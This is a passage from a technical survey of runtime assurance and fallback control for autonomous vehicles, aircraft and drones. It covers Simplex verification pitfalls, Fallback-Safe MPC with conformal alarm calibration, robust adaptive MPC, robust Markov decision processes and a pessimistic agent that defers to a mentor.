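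In the first example, the safety controller checks only that the car cannot pass the obstacle during the next period, not whether it could still stop afterwards. The model also assumes that the obstacle is always at least one braking distance away, which seems reasonable because no controller could cope with an obstacle that appears directly in front of the bumper. Suppose the car is standing 1 m from the obstacle, T is 1 s, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the braking distance is calculated for a deceleration of 3 m/s². Even at full acceleration the car would cover only 1 m in the next second, so the safety controller accepts a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, but it needs 0.54 m to stop.

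A real car would crash, but in the model the assumption about braking distance rules out an obstacle that close, so the obstacle must move at least 0.44 m further away before the next round. The proof covers only the runs in which the obstacle moves away.

A runtime monitor would detect that the real obstacle has not moved and trigger the fallback. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that this would be too late, because the car has already accelerated. To stop within 0.1 m, it would have to brake at 16.2 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

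The second example also requires the driving software never to move the car further than its braking distance in a single period. Since the obstacle is always at least that far away, the car cannot reach it, whatever the safety controller does. The proof would succeed even without the safety controller, so it provides no evidence that the controller works.

Selvaraj and colleagues argue that the fallback might brake needlessly at runtime in this case. They did not test this claim or the one about late braking, but the formula suggests how needless braking could happen. A stationary car has a braking distance of zero, so setting off would break the requirement. With the numbers from the first example, a car travelling below 6 m/s would break it just by holding its speed. Normal city driving would break the requirement constantly, and a monitor that enforced it would trigger the fallback each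 time.

Selvaraj and colleagues propose a check for each error. For the first, engineers confirm that the obstacle may stay where it is in every state the invariant allows. For the second, they confirm that the invariant can fail without the safety controller. The corrected safety controller uses essentially the rule that CESAR derived for the train, which requires the gap to cover a period of full acceleration and the braking afterwards. In the first example the required gap is 1.67 m, so the controller would not have let the car set off. The rule corrects the logic but still relies on an assumed deceleration. If that figure is too high, the corrected controller will also accept requests it should refuse.

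### Listing what a fallback uses

The baseline controller's proof, the switching rule and the estimate of the time left all depend on the example car's braking deceleration. Designers can find such shared dependencies by listing everything the fallback uses and marking which items it can no longer rely on after each kind of alarm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, similarly recommends that designers report a fallback's stopping set, its control authority (how strongly it can act), its maximum delay and the sensors it depends on.

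The example car's fallback is to brake to a stop in its lane. In the table, "kept" means the alarm gives no reason to doubt the item, and "unknown" means nobody has analysed the effect.

| What the fallback uses | Sensor fault | Changed dynamics | Unexpected behaviour by others | Event with no variable in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: braking at 6 m/s² | Kept, but hard to check | Lost | Kept | Unknown |
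| Sensors: speed and gap | Lost | Doubtful | Kept | Unknown |
| Map: where the car may stop | Doubtful | Kept | Kept | Doubtful |
| Others' behaviour: the obstacle stays put, traffic behind can stop | Doubtful | Doubtful | Lost | Unknown |
| Actuators: brakes respond within 0.5 s | Kept | Doubtful | Kept | Unknown |
| Computing: programs run on time | Kept | Kept | Kept | Unknown |
| Switching condition: take over at 46.1 m | Lost | Lost | Lost | Unknown |

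The switching condition is the most vulnerable part. It combines a measured gap to the obstacle, an assumed deceleration and the assumption that the obstacle is stationary, so it is invalid if any of the three is wrong. Warnings can fail in the same way. On Air France flight 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because it only worked with a plausible airspeed reading.

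Some doubtful entries are easy to overlook. A slippery road can make a car's speed estimate wrong even when its sensors are working, because a car that calculates its speed from wheel rotation assumes that the wheels are rolling. Mao and colleagues define slip as the difference between the vehicle's speed and the speed implied by its wheels. If the wheels lock at 20 m/s, the wheel sensors correctly measure no rotation, and a fallback that relied on them would treat the car as stopped. The same road lengthens the stopping distance of the traffic behind.

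The sensor row also matters for the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer assume that every reading is within a known error Δ of the true value. Two correct readings of a constant speed can then differ by 2Δ, so a monitor that compares only successive readings must accept jumps of that size. Over n steps, the true value could drift by as much as 2Δ(n + 1) from what the model predicts. In their example of an intruding aircraft, such a monitor accepts excessive drift at two readings and raises the alarm only at the next one, when a single jump exceeds the limit. Their improved version adds an estimator that detects drift sooner by carrying the range of possible values forward from one reading to the next. It still relies on the error staying within Δ, which a faulty sensor can exceed.

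None of the alarms clearly means that the fallback can no longer rely on its computing platform, but designers should still list the platform as a dependency. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes early Simplex designs in which the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module shared one processor and operating system. This protects only against faults in the advanced controller's logic. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes the baseline controller or the decision module. Some later designs run these two components on separate hardware from the advanced controller.

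To use the table, a designer looks down the column for the cause of the alarm and checks whether the fallback needs anything that is no longer reliable. If several causes could explain the alarm, the designer compares their columns and takes the worst entry for each item. For the ambiguous reading of 3 m/s² instead of 6, the designer combines the columns for a sensor fault and changed dynamics, which leaves computing as the only item still marked "kept". The car may well brake anyway, but the designer cannot cite the original proof as evidence that braking is safe. Giving the fallback different sensors or algorithms can reduce its reliance on whatever failed.

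### When weaker assumptions are enough

One could object that this requirement is too strict. Every fallback has to assume something, and its assumptions only need to be weaker than those of normal operation. If normal operation assumes braking at 6 m/s² and the fallback assumes only that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², an alarm about the first assumption does not refute the second.

The reply is correct when the world violates the narrower set of assumptions but not the wider one. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) tested such a case. In the standard method, a computer predicts the path a machine would take under a backup controller and permits only commands that keep this path safe. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) observes that the method "implicitly assumes that the dynamical model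 is perfect". Van Wijk and colleagues instead assume that an unknown disturbance never exceeds a bound ξ. They surround the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain every path the disturbance could cause, and require the whole tube to be safe.

In the paper's simulation, a spacecraft must not rotate faster than 1 radian per second, despite a disturbance of 0.1 radians per second squared. The standard method broke the limit several times, while the robust method kept to it. As in RSimplex, the set of states with a guarantee shrinks as the disturbance bound grows. Looking further ahead enlarges this set at first, because the backup controller has more time to reach a refuge. But with the paper's general-purpose bound, the tube widens exponentially, so looking too far ahead shrinks the set again. The backup controller's strength also limits the guarantee. In the paper's simpler example,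 the controller can push back with an acceleration of at most 1 unit, and it is sure to reach its refuge only if the disturbance is weaker than that.

Mao and colleagues show both outcomes with a simulated one-fifth-scale truck. Their baseline controller estimates the error in its model and compensates for it, much as RSimplex does. On grass, it held the truck at its target speed without excessive wheel slip, whereas an ordinary controller with the same model lost control. The truck then drove from dirt and grass onto snow, for which it had no model, and the compensating controller also failed because the error was too large.

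A version that learned a new model from its first two seconds on the snow succeeded, but the test conditions helped it considerably. Mao and colleagues assumed that the truck's sensors would detect the snow in advance, and they slowed the truck from 10 m/s to 1 m/s when it was still 7 m away. At that speed, the truck travels about 2 m during two seconds of learning. At 20 m/s it would travel 40 m, nearly the example car's entire original stopping distance.

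Designers must also set the bounds in advance. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* assumes bounds on both the size of the disturbance and how fast it changes, and suggests calculating them from simulations or test data. If nobody tested the machine on ice, the data will not include the effect of ice. Driving from dry asphalt onto ice could also change the disturbance faster than the assumed rate, even if its size stayed within bounds. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes more generally that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed bounds.

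Even if the bounds are right, the machine must be in a state from which the weaker assumptions guarantee safety when the alarm sounds. This requirement is the most common problem with the reply. A car designed to brake at 2 m/s² must let its baseline controller take over 114.1 m from an obstacle, instead of 46.1 m. If the car switches to the longer distance only after an alarm, it may already be 60 m from the obstacle, where the more cautious proof doesn't apply. For that proof to apply, the car must either use the longer distance all the time, even on dry roads where it isn't needed, or receive a warning, such as a weather report, while it is still at least 114.1 m away.

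Some methods prepare a series of fallbacks with successively weaker assumptions. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) arranges models of the environment in tiers, each with its own goals. The program moves to a lower tier when an observation contradicts the current one. If the observation fits several lower tiers, the program has to guess, and if later evidence shows that it guessed wrong, it cannot switch to the right tier and must give up still more of its goals. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, instead revise the specification after a violation, looking for assumptions that fit what happened and weakening the system's guarantees as little as possible. In their case studies, they found revisions that kept all the original guarantees, but revised assumptions may not fit the next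 violation.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) argues that a controller should keep pursuing its goals even when no guarantee is left, because the worst case may not occur. Its example is a flight control system designed for up to 100 aircraft, which may cope with far more if they do not all signal an emergency at once. Similarly, the example car should brake on the slippery road even though stopping is no longer guaranteed. Braking removes a third of its kinetic energy before impact, and if the obstacle is a lorry that pulls away in time, the car will not hit it.

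## Planning a fallback that does not use the failed component

Emergency braking fails on a slippery road because it needs grip. Similarly, a drone whose camera has failed cannot use it to find a landing place. Engineers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which component might fail and making sure the machine always has a plan that works without it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents such a method for machines that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images.

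The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer uses a model of the machine to find the best sequence of actions within the safety limits for the next few seconds. The machine carries out only the first action, then the computer takes new measurements and plans again.

### Recovery sets

Fallback-Safe MPC is designed for machines whose perception system estimates their full state from images, and whose estimates can become badly wrong without warning. The method assumes that simpler sensors always provide an accurate fallback measurement y = g(x), where x is the true state. For example, an aircraft taxiing along a runway may use a camera to estimate its heading and its distance from the centreline, while internal sensors measure its speed. If the camera fails, the aircraft cannot carry on as before, because its computer cannot work out its position from speed alone.

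A recovery set is a set of safe states in which the machine can stay indefinitely using only the fallback measurement. Formally, a set R of safe states is a recovery set if there is a rule π that chooses actions from y and satisfies

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every x ∈ R and every w ∈ W.

Here f is the model that gives the next state, and W is the set of disturbances the designers allow for, such as gusts of wind. The recoverable region of a Simplex system is defined similarly, except that the system's baseline controller may use the full state.

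An aircraft stopped on the runway with its brakes on is in a recovery set because it stays there whatever the camera shows. A drone that has landed in a field is also in a recovery set. A drone that needs its camera to hover in place is not, because the wind could carry it into a building if the camera failed.

### Two plans at every step

The designers first choose how much perception error the machine should tolerate in normal operation. For the taxiing aircraft, they chose 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. At every step, the computer solves a single optimisation problem to find two plans. The normal plan uses the camera to carry out the task. The fallback plan uses only the fallback measurement and must bring the machine into the recovery set within T + 1 steps.

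The computer calculates every state that the fallback plan could lead to, given the tolerated error in the state estimate and the allowed disturbances. All of these states must be safe, and the final ones must all lie in the recovery set.

Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 m/s and its fallback plan is to brake steadily to a stop in 5 s without steering. It travels 12.5 m while braking. If its heading estimate is wrong by 7 degrees, it drifts 12.5 × sin 7° = 1.5 m to one side, and its estimated starting position may also be wrong by 1.3 m. To be sure of stopping within 6 m of the centreline, its estimated position must be within 3.2 m of the centreline when it starts to brake, even if its estimated heading is parallel to the centreline.

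The two plans must also begin with the same action. If an alarm sounds after the machine has carried out that action, the machine has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest without a new estimate from the failed camera. If there is no alarm, the computer plans again. It can always form a valid fallback plan by taking the remainder of the previous one and adding a step of the rule π at the end, provided that the machine started with a valid fallback plan and the perception error stays within the tolerated limits until the alarm.

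### Calibrating the alarm

The alarm must sound by the first step at which the perception error exceeds those limits. The computer cannot measure this error during operation because it doesn't know the true state. It has an anomaly score, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar images but does not by itself guarantee anything about the error.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such a score into a decision with a known error rate. Engineers record trial runs in which they also measure the true state. From each run with excessive perception error, they keep the anomaly score at the first step where the error was too large. Suppose they have n such scores, and k of them are higher than the current score. Leaving ties aside, the alarm sounds if

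(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ.

The chance of missing a fault is then at most δ + 1/(n + 1), provided new faults arise under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

Suppose the engineers have 19 recorded faults and accept a 10 percent chance of missing a new one. They set δ to 0.05, so the alarm sounds unless all 19 recorded scores are higher than the current one. A new fault's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so there is a 5 percent chance that it is the lowest and the alarm misses it. Meeting the 10 percent limit without the alarm sounding all the time requires at least 10 recorded faults, and a 1 percent limit requires at least 100.

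Successive images from one run resemble each other, which would normally invalidate this kind of statistical analysis. The method avoids this by using one score per run. A fault can be missed only if the alarm does not sound at the first faulty step, so limiting the chance of that is enough.

The examples used to calibrate a monitor determine which kind of error engineers can limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrated its monitor separately on each of 10 datasets of 50 simulated unsafe flights. In tests on 500 flights, the rate of missed failures stayed below the chosen limit. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrated only on successful runs, so it can limit false alarms but not missed failures.

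Calibration does not make an alarm independent of the world model. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot that must not spill a bottle switches to its fallback when a learned world model predicts a high chance of a spill. If the robot meets a situation that was not in the world model's training data, the model may predict no spill and the robot may never switch.

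### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone prove that the machine respects all its safety limits throughout a run with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − d.

The term d measures how much conditions at the time of a fault differ between the calibration runs and real operation. It is zero if the conditions are the same and engineers collect the calibration data with the planning method used in operation. If conditions change, bounding d tightly requires further assumptions.

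The guarantee also depends on the following assumptions:

- The model of the machine's dynamics is correct, and disturbances stay within known bounds.
- The remaining sensors are accurate at all times.
- The designers know a recovery set and a rule that keeps the machine in it.
- The machine starts with a valid fallback plan, and there is no alarm at the first step.
- The calibration runs are independent of each other and include enough faults.
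- The run has a fixed maximum length.

The computer must also finish planning on time. *Physical AI* warns that a timing failure can defeat both the fallback and the program that approves commands. For linear machines, the computer can efficiently check all possible errors and disturbances. For nonlinear machines, the paper proposes checking a random sample, which only approximates the condition in the proof.

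Fallback-Safe MPC protects against perception errors but not against errors in the dynamics model. For example, the aircraft could slide off an icy runway even if its alarm were perfectly calibrated.

### Results for an aircraft and a drone

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested the method in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. They trained the aircraft's neural network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In a third of the test runs, they introduced conditions such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur, with random severity. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 s and the aircraft left the runway every time.

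The experiment used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The rate of missed faults stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting tested. The false alarm rate was close to zero even when the chance of a miss was limited to 5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway.

The false alarm rate counts only runs in which the perception error stayed within the tolerated limits, but an error can exceed those limits without causing an accident. More than 80 percent of the runs that ended in a fallback would otherwise have ended off the runway, so in up to a fifth of them the aircraft stopped when it could safely have continued.

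The drone simulations illustrate the planning but provide no failure or false alarm rates. They cover two scenarios and assume a perfect alarm. In the first, the drone used its camera to land, and its fallback was to climb away. When the camera failed after 1.5 s, the drone flew to safety, while a drone with ordinary MPC crashed. In the second, the drone had to cross a road 2 m wide, and its fallback was to land on either side. It slowed before the road until it found a plan to reach the far side safely. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its camera failed crash-landed on the road.

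### Two other fallbacks for taxiing

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied a similar aircraft in the same simulator. They first computed the states from which its camera-based controller would steer it off the runway within 10 s. In one case, the neural network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. This happened in the morning but not at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

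They used these results to train a detector that flags images likely to lead to an accident, and tried two fallbacks. In the first, whenever the detector flags an image, the aircraft takes its position and heading from another sensor, such as GPS, and keeps the same steering formula. This greatly reduced the set of dangerous starting states, though they give no figure. They simulated the extra sensor by adding random noise to the true values, so they did not test a GPS failure or a lasting error in one direction.

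The other fallback needs no extra sensor. Each time the detector flags an image, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s. It returns to normal control when an image looks safe. This cut the share of dangerous starting states by 42 percent, from 25.75 to 14.83 percent. The system processed 25 images a second, so if it flagged all of them, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s would need 20 s and 50 m to stop. Fallback-Safe MPC would allow such a slow stop only if the aircraft were guaranteed to stay on the runway throughout.

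The GPS fallback depends less on the camera than the slowing fallback does, because the slowing fallback uses later camera images to decide when the danger has passed. Both rely on the camera for the alarm. Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated the detector to catch 99.5 percent of dangerous images, but it caught 98.1 percent on clear evenings at Newark, an airport not in its training data. At San Francisco, which was also not in the training data, it caught 99.9 percent but classified only 72.3 percent of all images correctly, and nearly all its mistakes were false alarms. It also had trouble with yellow lines on a test runway, because none of the training runways had them.

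Their study also found a weakness in alarms that respond to perception errors. Some large errors did no harm because the controller later corrected the aircraft's course, while some small ones led it off the runway. Fallback-Safe MPC deals with the small errors by planning for them, but it still stops the aircraft for large errors that would have been harmless.

### Successors and hardware tests

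Later work has added more fallback options and moved from simulation to real drones. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which keeps several recovery plans open at once. A fast program compares each observation with the drone's past experience. If something is unusual, a slower language model determines whether it matters and which recovery plan to use. The recovery plans all begin with the same actions, which last for as long as the language model may need, so every plan remains available until it responds.

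In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. Fallback-Safe MPC, which does not allow for a slow decision, did so in 23 percent, and a planner that started only after the alarm did so in 15 percent. In demonstration flights that gave no success rate, a real drone landed normally when it saw an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard, and diverted when another drone was in its landing spot. The fast check took about 0.05 s on a computer small enough for a drone to carry. The language model ran on a remote server and took about 3 s to answer.

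AESOP's designers have to specify the recovery areas in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement with FORTRESS. During normal flight, a model that interprets images and text looks for possible landing places, such as empty roofs, and stores their positions. After an alarm, the drone plans a route to one of them that avoids hazards such as fires and people. This succeeded in more than 90 percent of simulated cases. On a real drone, finding landing places in advance took about 6 s, and planning the route after the alarm took 1.3 s on average.

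FORTRESS can therefore find refuges that nobody listed beforehand, but it is somewhat less independent than the original method. The image model sometimes suggested landing places near people or cars, and the drone needs working cameras to recognise such hazards. In the real flights, an external motion-capture system also supplied the drone's position. AESOP likewise assumes that the drone knows its state. Neither method handles the failure that Fallback-Safe MPC was designed for, in which the machine loses track of its position.

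Another approach is to correct faulty perception instead of abandoning it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses recorded data to infer which true states could have produced each output of the perception system. The uncorrected system was unsafe in 45 of 54 simulated driving scenarios, and the correction made 33 of those safe. In the other 12, the true state was not among those inferred from the data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) computes a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and allows an aircraft on a taxiway to take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. Both methods may fail in conditions that the calibration data do not represent, where a fallback that doesn't use the camera would still be useful.

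### The price in normal operation

A vehicle with Fallback-Safe MPC must always stay close enough to a recovery set to reach it within T + 1 steps. In the drone simulation, this was 11 steps of 0.15 s, or 1.65 s. If a road were so wide that the drone could not land on either side within 1.65 s of reaching the middle, the drone could not cross it, even with a working camera. The designers could allow more steps, but the uncertainty about the drone's position would grow over the extra steps.

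Without this restriction, the alarm might sound when the machine is still safe but can no longer avoid becoming unsafe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies controllers for mobile phone networks, describes overlooking such states as a common error.

If the designers tolerate more perception error, the fallback interrupts the machine less often, but the machine has to be more cautious all the time. Doubling the error limits for the taxiing aircraft to 2.6 m and 14 degrees would force it to keep its estimated position within 0.4 m of the centreline, instead of 3.2 m.

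If every plan must end in a refuge, a robot in a crowded place may have no permissible plan. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots that move among pedestrians, instead limits how often the robot comes too close to people over a long period. This lets the robot keep moving through a crowd, but it does not guarantee a way out at every moment.

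## Acting on the set of models the data still allow

Fallback-Safe MPC protects a machine whose camera has failed, but its proof requires a correct model of the machine's dynamics. If the dynamics have changed, the machine may still be able to use a model, because an observation that rules out one world model is usually consistent with many similar ones. If the example car's brakes cannot deliver 6 m/s², they may still deliver 5, 3 or 2. The machine can discard every model that the data rule out and choose actions that are safe under all the rest.

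### Discarding models and planning for the worst case

Designers begin with a class M₀ of models that they consider possible. For the car, this could be every braking deceleration from 2 to 6 m/s². They also set a limit on measurement errors and disturbances. Without one, the computer could blame any surprising reading on noise and would never discard anything. After each measurement, it removes the models that could not have produced that measurement. What remains is the consistent model set,

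M_t = M_{t−1} ∩ Δ_t,

where Δ_t contains every model under which the measurement at time t was possible. Control engineers call this set-membership identification, and Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer, in *Robust MPC with recursive model update*, trace it back to the 1960s. If the true model is in M₀ and the error limits are correct, the true model stays in the set forever, because it could have produced every measurement.

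The machine then chooses the action with the best worst case:

u_t = arg max_u min_{m ∈ M_t} V(m, u),

where V(m, u) is a score for taking action u if m is the true model.

Suppose a bend limits the car's view to 60 m of clear road. Let the score be the car's speed if it could stop within that distance, and zero otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of a, the highest safe speed is

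v = −a/2 + √(a²/4 + 120a).

For the original deceleration of 6 m/s², this gives a safe speed of 24.0 m/s. Once an alarm shows that this figure is wrong, the deceleration may be as low as 2 m/s², and the car has to slow to 14.5 m/s. It then brakes hard for a moment and measures 3 m/s², with an error of at most 0.5. The true deceleration must therefore be between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s², so the lower bound rises to 2.5 and the safe speed to 16.1 m/s. A baseline controller verified for 2 m/s² would have kept the car at 14.5 m/s regardless of the measurement.

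The test also lowers the upper bound from 6 to 3.5, but this does not change the safe speed, which depends only on the weakest braking still possible.

### Robust adaptive control

Lorenzen and colleagues turn this idea into a control method for linear systems, called robust adaptive MPC. The machine moves according to

x_{k+1} = A(θ)x_k + B(θ)u_k + w_k,

where x is the state, u the command, w a disturbance of limited size and θ a list of unknown parameters, such as masses or friction coefficients. At each step, the computer does the following:

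1. It measures the state and discards every θ whose prediction was further off than a disturbance could explain.
2. It looks for a plan and a matching tube that contains every state the machine could reach under any remaining θ and any allowed disturbance.
3. It requires the whole tube to respect the safety limits and to end in a region where a simple fixed controller can keep the machine safe.
4. Among the plans that qualify, it picks the one that performs best under a single best estimate of θ, and carries out the first action.

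The machine therefore uses the worst case to determine which plans are permissible and the best estimate to choose among them. Lorenzen and colleagues prove that if the true θ is in the initial set and a permissible plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step and the machine never breaks its limits. As in Fallback-Safe MPC, the rest of the previous plan stays valid, here because that plan already allowed for every model in the new set.

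In return, the designers must find one simple controller that stabilises the machine for every θ in the initial set, before the machine has learned anything. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge this is restrictive but consider it generally unavoidable if the machine must always respect its limits.

The exact set can also become too complicated to store, because each measurement may add new faces to its boundary. The computer can enclose it in a simpler shape, such as the box that *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) uses. This shape always contains the true model, though it may also contain some models that the data have refuted.

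Even with perfect sensors, a machine collects data only about the actions it takes. A car travelling at constant speed collects no data about its brakes. In a simulation with three unknown parameters, Lorenzen and colleagues forced the commands to keep varying. The state then moved in a repeating loop, which the controller shifted away from the safety limit so that the variation did no harm, and the set of possible models shrank towards a single point. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2019) instead makes such variation one of the controller's goals, and designers choose how much performance to give up for it.

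What the machine has learned can also go out of date. Lorenzen and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit on how fast θ can drift. After discarding refuted models, the computer expands the remaining set by the largest change possible in one step, without going beyond the initial class. It expands the set further for each future step in the plan. Suppose the car's braking deceleration can change by at most 0.05 m/s² per second. Right after the test brake, the safe speed is then 15.7 m/s instead of 16.1 m/s, because the grip could get worse while the car is stopping. Without another test, the lower bound on deceleration is back at 2 m/s² after 10 s. As with the robust backup controllers, a sudden change from asphalt to ice would exceed the assumed limit.

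*Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) uses the same kind of expansion for a spacecraft that has to free a stuck structure on another spacecraft. The controller estimates the structure's changing properties from only the most recent measurements.

A smaller set of models does not always give the machine more room to act. *Planning to Learn* (2026) compared a new robust adaptive controller with two set-membership methods on a simulated quadrotor drone. The set-membership methods ended with smaller parameter sets but larger tubes of possible positions, and a larger tube means the drone must stay farther from obstacles. On a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, the new controller took about 8 milliseconds to compute each plan.

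### Robust Markov decision processes

Robust adaptive MPC treats disturbances as bounded but otherwise arbitrary. Many AI planning methods use probabilities instead. A Markov decision process describes a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the chosen action. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) replaces each of these probability distributions with a set P(s, a) of possible ones for state s and action a. The worst-case rule becomes

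V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ P(s,a)} [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′)V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A computer can solve this by starting with a guess for V and applying the formula repeatedly. If the true probabilities are in the sets, the resulting policy earns at least V(s) on average. This is a guarantee about averages, so a single run may still go badly.

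The formula relies on a condition that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the worst case in one state does not limit the worst case in another. This condition can make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a robot must take one step to the right and one back to the left in a wind of unknown direction. Each step has a 95 percent chance of success if the wind helps and a 65 percent chance if it hinders. A steady wind helps one step and hinders the other, so the chance that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.65, or 62 percent. A rectangular model also includes a wind that hinders both steps, which lowers the figure to 42 percent.

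Dropping the condition makes the calculation much harder. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, covers several compromises, including the "lightning does not strike twice" set, which limits how often the probabilities can deviate from their normal values.

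Nilim and El Ghaoui published a similar method in 2005. Cohen and Hutter object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that both methods assume the machine knows roughly the probabilities in every state. To learn these probabilities from experience, a machine would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### Discarding controllers instead of models

In the 1990s, Safonov and Tsao proposed unfalsified control, a method that rejects controllers without using a model of the machine. Engineers draw up a list of candidate controllers and a performance requirement, and the computer checks the candidates against recorded commands and measurements. It can reject a candidate even if that candidate has never controlled the machine.

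For example, each candidate sets a car's acceleration to k times the difference between the desired speed and the actual speed. The car must never exceed the desired speed by more than 1 m/s. At one moment in the record, the car was travelling at 13 m/s and the controller in charge commanded a deceleration of 3 m/s². A candidate with k = 2 would have given that command only if the desired speed had been 11.5 m/s. The car would then have been 1.5 m/s above the desired speed, so the computer rejects the candidate. For k = 4, the desired speed would have been 12.25 m/s and the car only 0.75 m/s above it, so the candidate stays on the list.

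The switching eventually stops and the machine is stable if the list is finite and includes a controller that stabilises the machine, and if the requirement exposes instability whichever controller is in use. But Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon warn that the algorithm can leave a destabilising controller connected for a long time before the data rule it out. That may be tolerable in a chemical plant with a separate emergency shutdown, but a car could crash in the meantime.

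### When the set is empty, wrong or too wide

The measurements may eventually rule out every model in the class. The program must check for this explicitly and treat it as an invalidation alarm. Without the check, it could approve any action, because every action is trivially safe under all remaining models when none remain.

Before that happens, the set may exclude the true model. Suppose the tyres can deliver 3 m/s², but vibration causes an error of 0.8 in the first test brake, although the designers assumed at most 0.5. The car measures 3.8 and keeps only decelerations from 3.3 to 4.3. It now drives at 18.3 m/s when only 17.5 is safe, and after an emergency stop it would still be moving at 5.5 m/s at the end of the clear road. No alarm sounds, because the set is not empty. If a second test gives 2.6, only values from 2.1 to 3.1 fit that test. None of them are in the set, so the set becomes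 empty and the car detects the contradiction.

Designers who widen a model class only until the contradiction disappears get a dangerously narrow set. Here, that means raising the error limit to 0.6, where the ranges from the two tests meet at exactly 3.2 m/s². The car would treat this figure as certain, but it is still too high. A limit of 1 leaves a range from 2.8 to 3.6 m/s², which includes the true value and gives a safe speed of 17.0 m/s.

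They can also widen the class by adding new causes. If they allow for a faulty speed sensor that exaggerates deceleration by up to half, the original reading of 3 m/s² could come from a true deceleration of only 1.7. The test brake can then no longer raise the lower bound above 2, and the car has to stay at 14.5 m/s. If they leave this fault out and it occurs, the faulty readings may still agree with one another, in which case the set would shrink around a wrong value and never become empty. Extra parameters also slow the calculations.

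Widening the class during operation can also break the guarantee for robust adaptive MPC, which holds only if the set never grows by more than the computer has already planned for. For example, a car travelling at 16.1 m/s when the lower bound returns to 2 m/s² needs about 73 m to stop but can see only 60 m.

Sometimes no action is safe under every remaining model. At 20 m/s with 60 m of clear road, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more to stop in time, but the maximum braking may range from 2 to 6 m/s² across the remaining models. The worst-case rule then can't distinguish braking from accelerating, because every action scores zero with the score used above. Designers can avoid this if they score crashes by severity. The rule would then choose full braking, since it limits the speed at the end of the clear road to 14.1 m/s in the worst case.

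In practice, the set of models can quickly become too wide for a robust method to handle. In *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems*, Kohler (2026) tried robust adaptive MPC on a simulated chain of ten masses joined by springs. The method needed to handle ±50 percent uncertainty in the physical parameters, but it had no solution even at ±20 percent. Another robust adaptive method failed at 6 percent on a simulated quadrotor.

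Kohler's alternative plans with a single best estimate, which it keeps updating. It allows the machine to exceed its limits but penalizes plans that do so. The bound on the total excess over time is proportional to the noise, the disturbances, the drift and the initial error. On the chain of masses, the controller broke the limit in the first few steps and hardly at all afterwards. Without learning, the cumulative violation was 698 times as large. A bound on the total may be enough for a temperature limit, where a brief excess does little harm, but it does not rule out a collision in the first few steps.

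### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter apply the worst-case rule to an idealised AI agent that can face any environment. Its class of models can be wide enough to include every probabilistic world model that a computer could simulate, which makes it unlikely that the truth lies outside the class. The agent weights each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

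The agent also has a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent defers to the mentor when every action has a worst-case score of zero. It may also defer when a random sample from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better. Cohen and Hutter's design therefore covers the case where the set of models is so wide that no action is acceptable, but the environment has to wait while the mentor decides.

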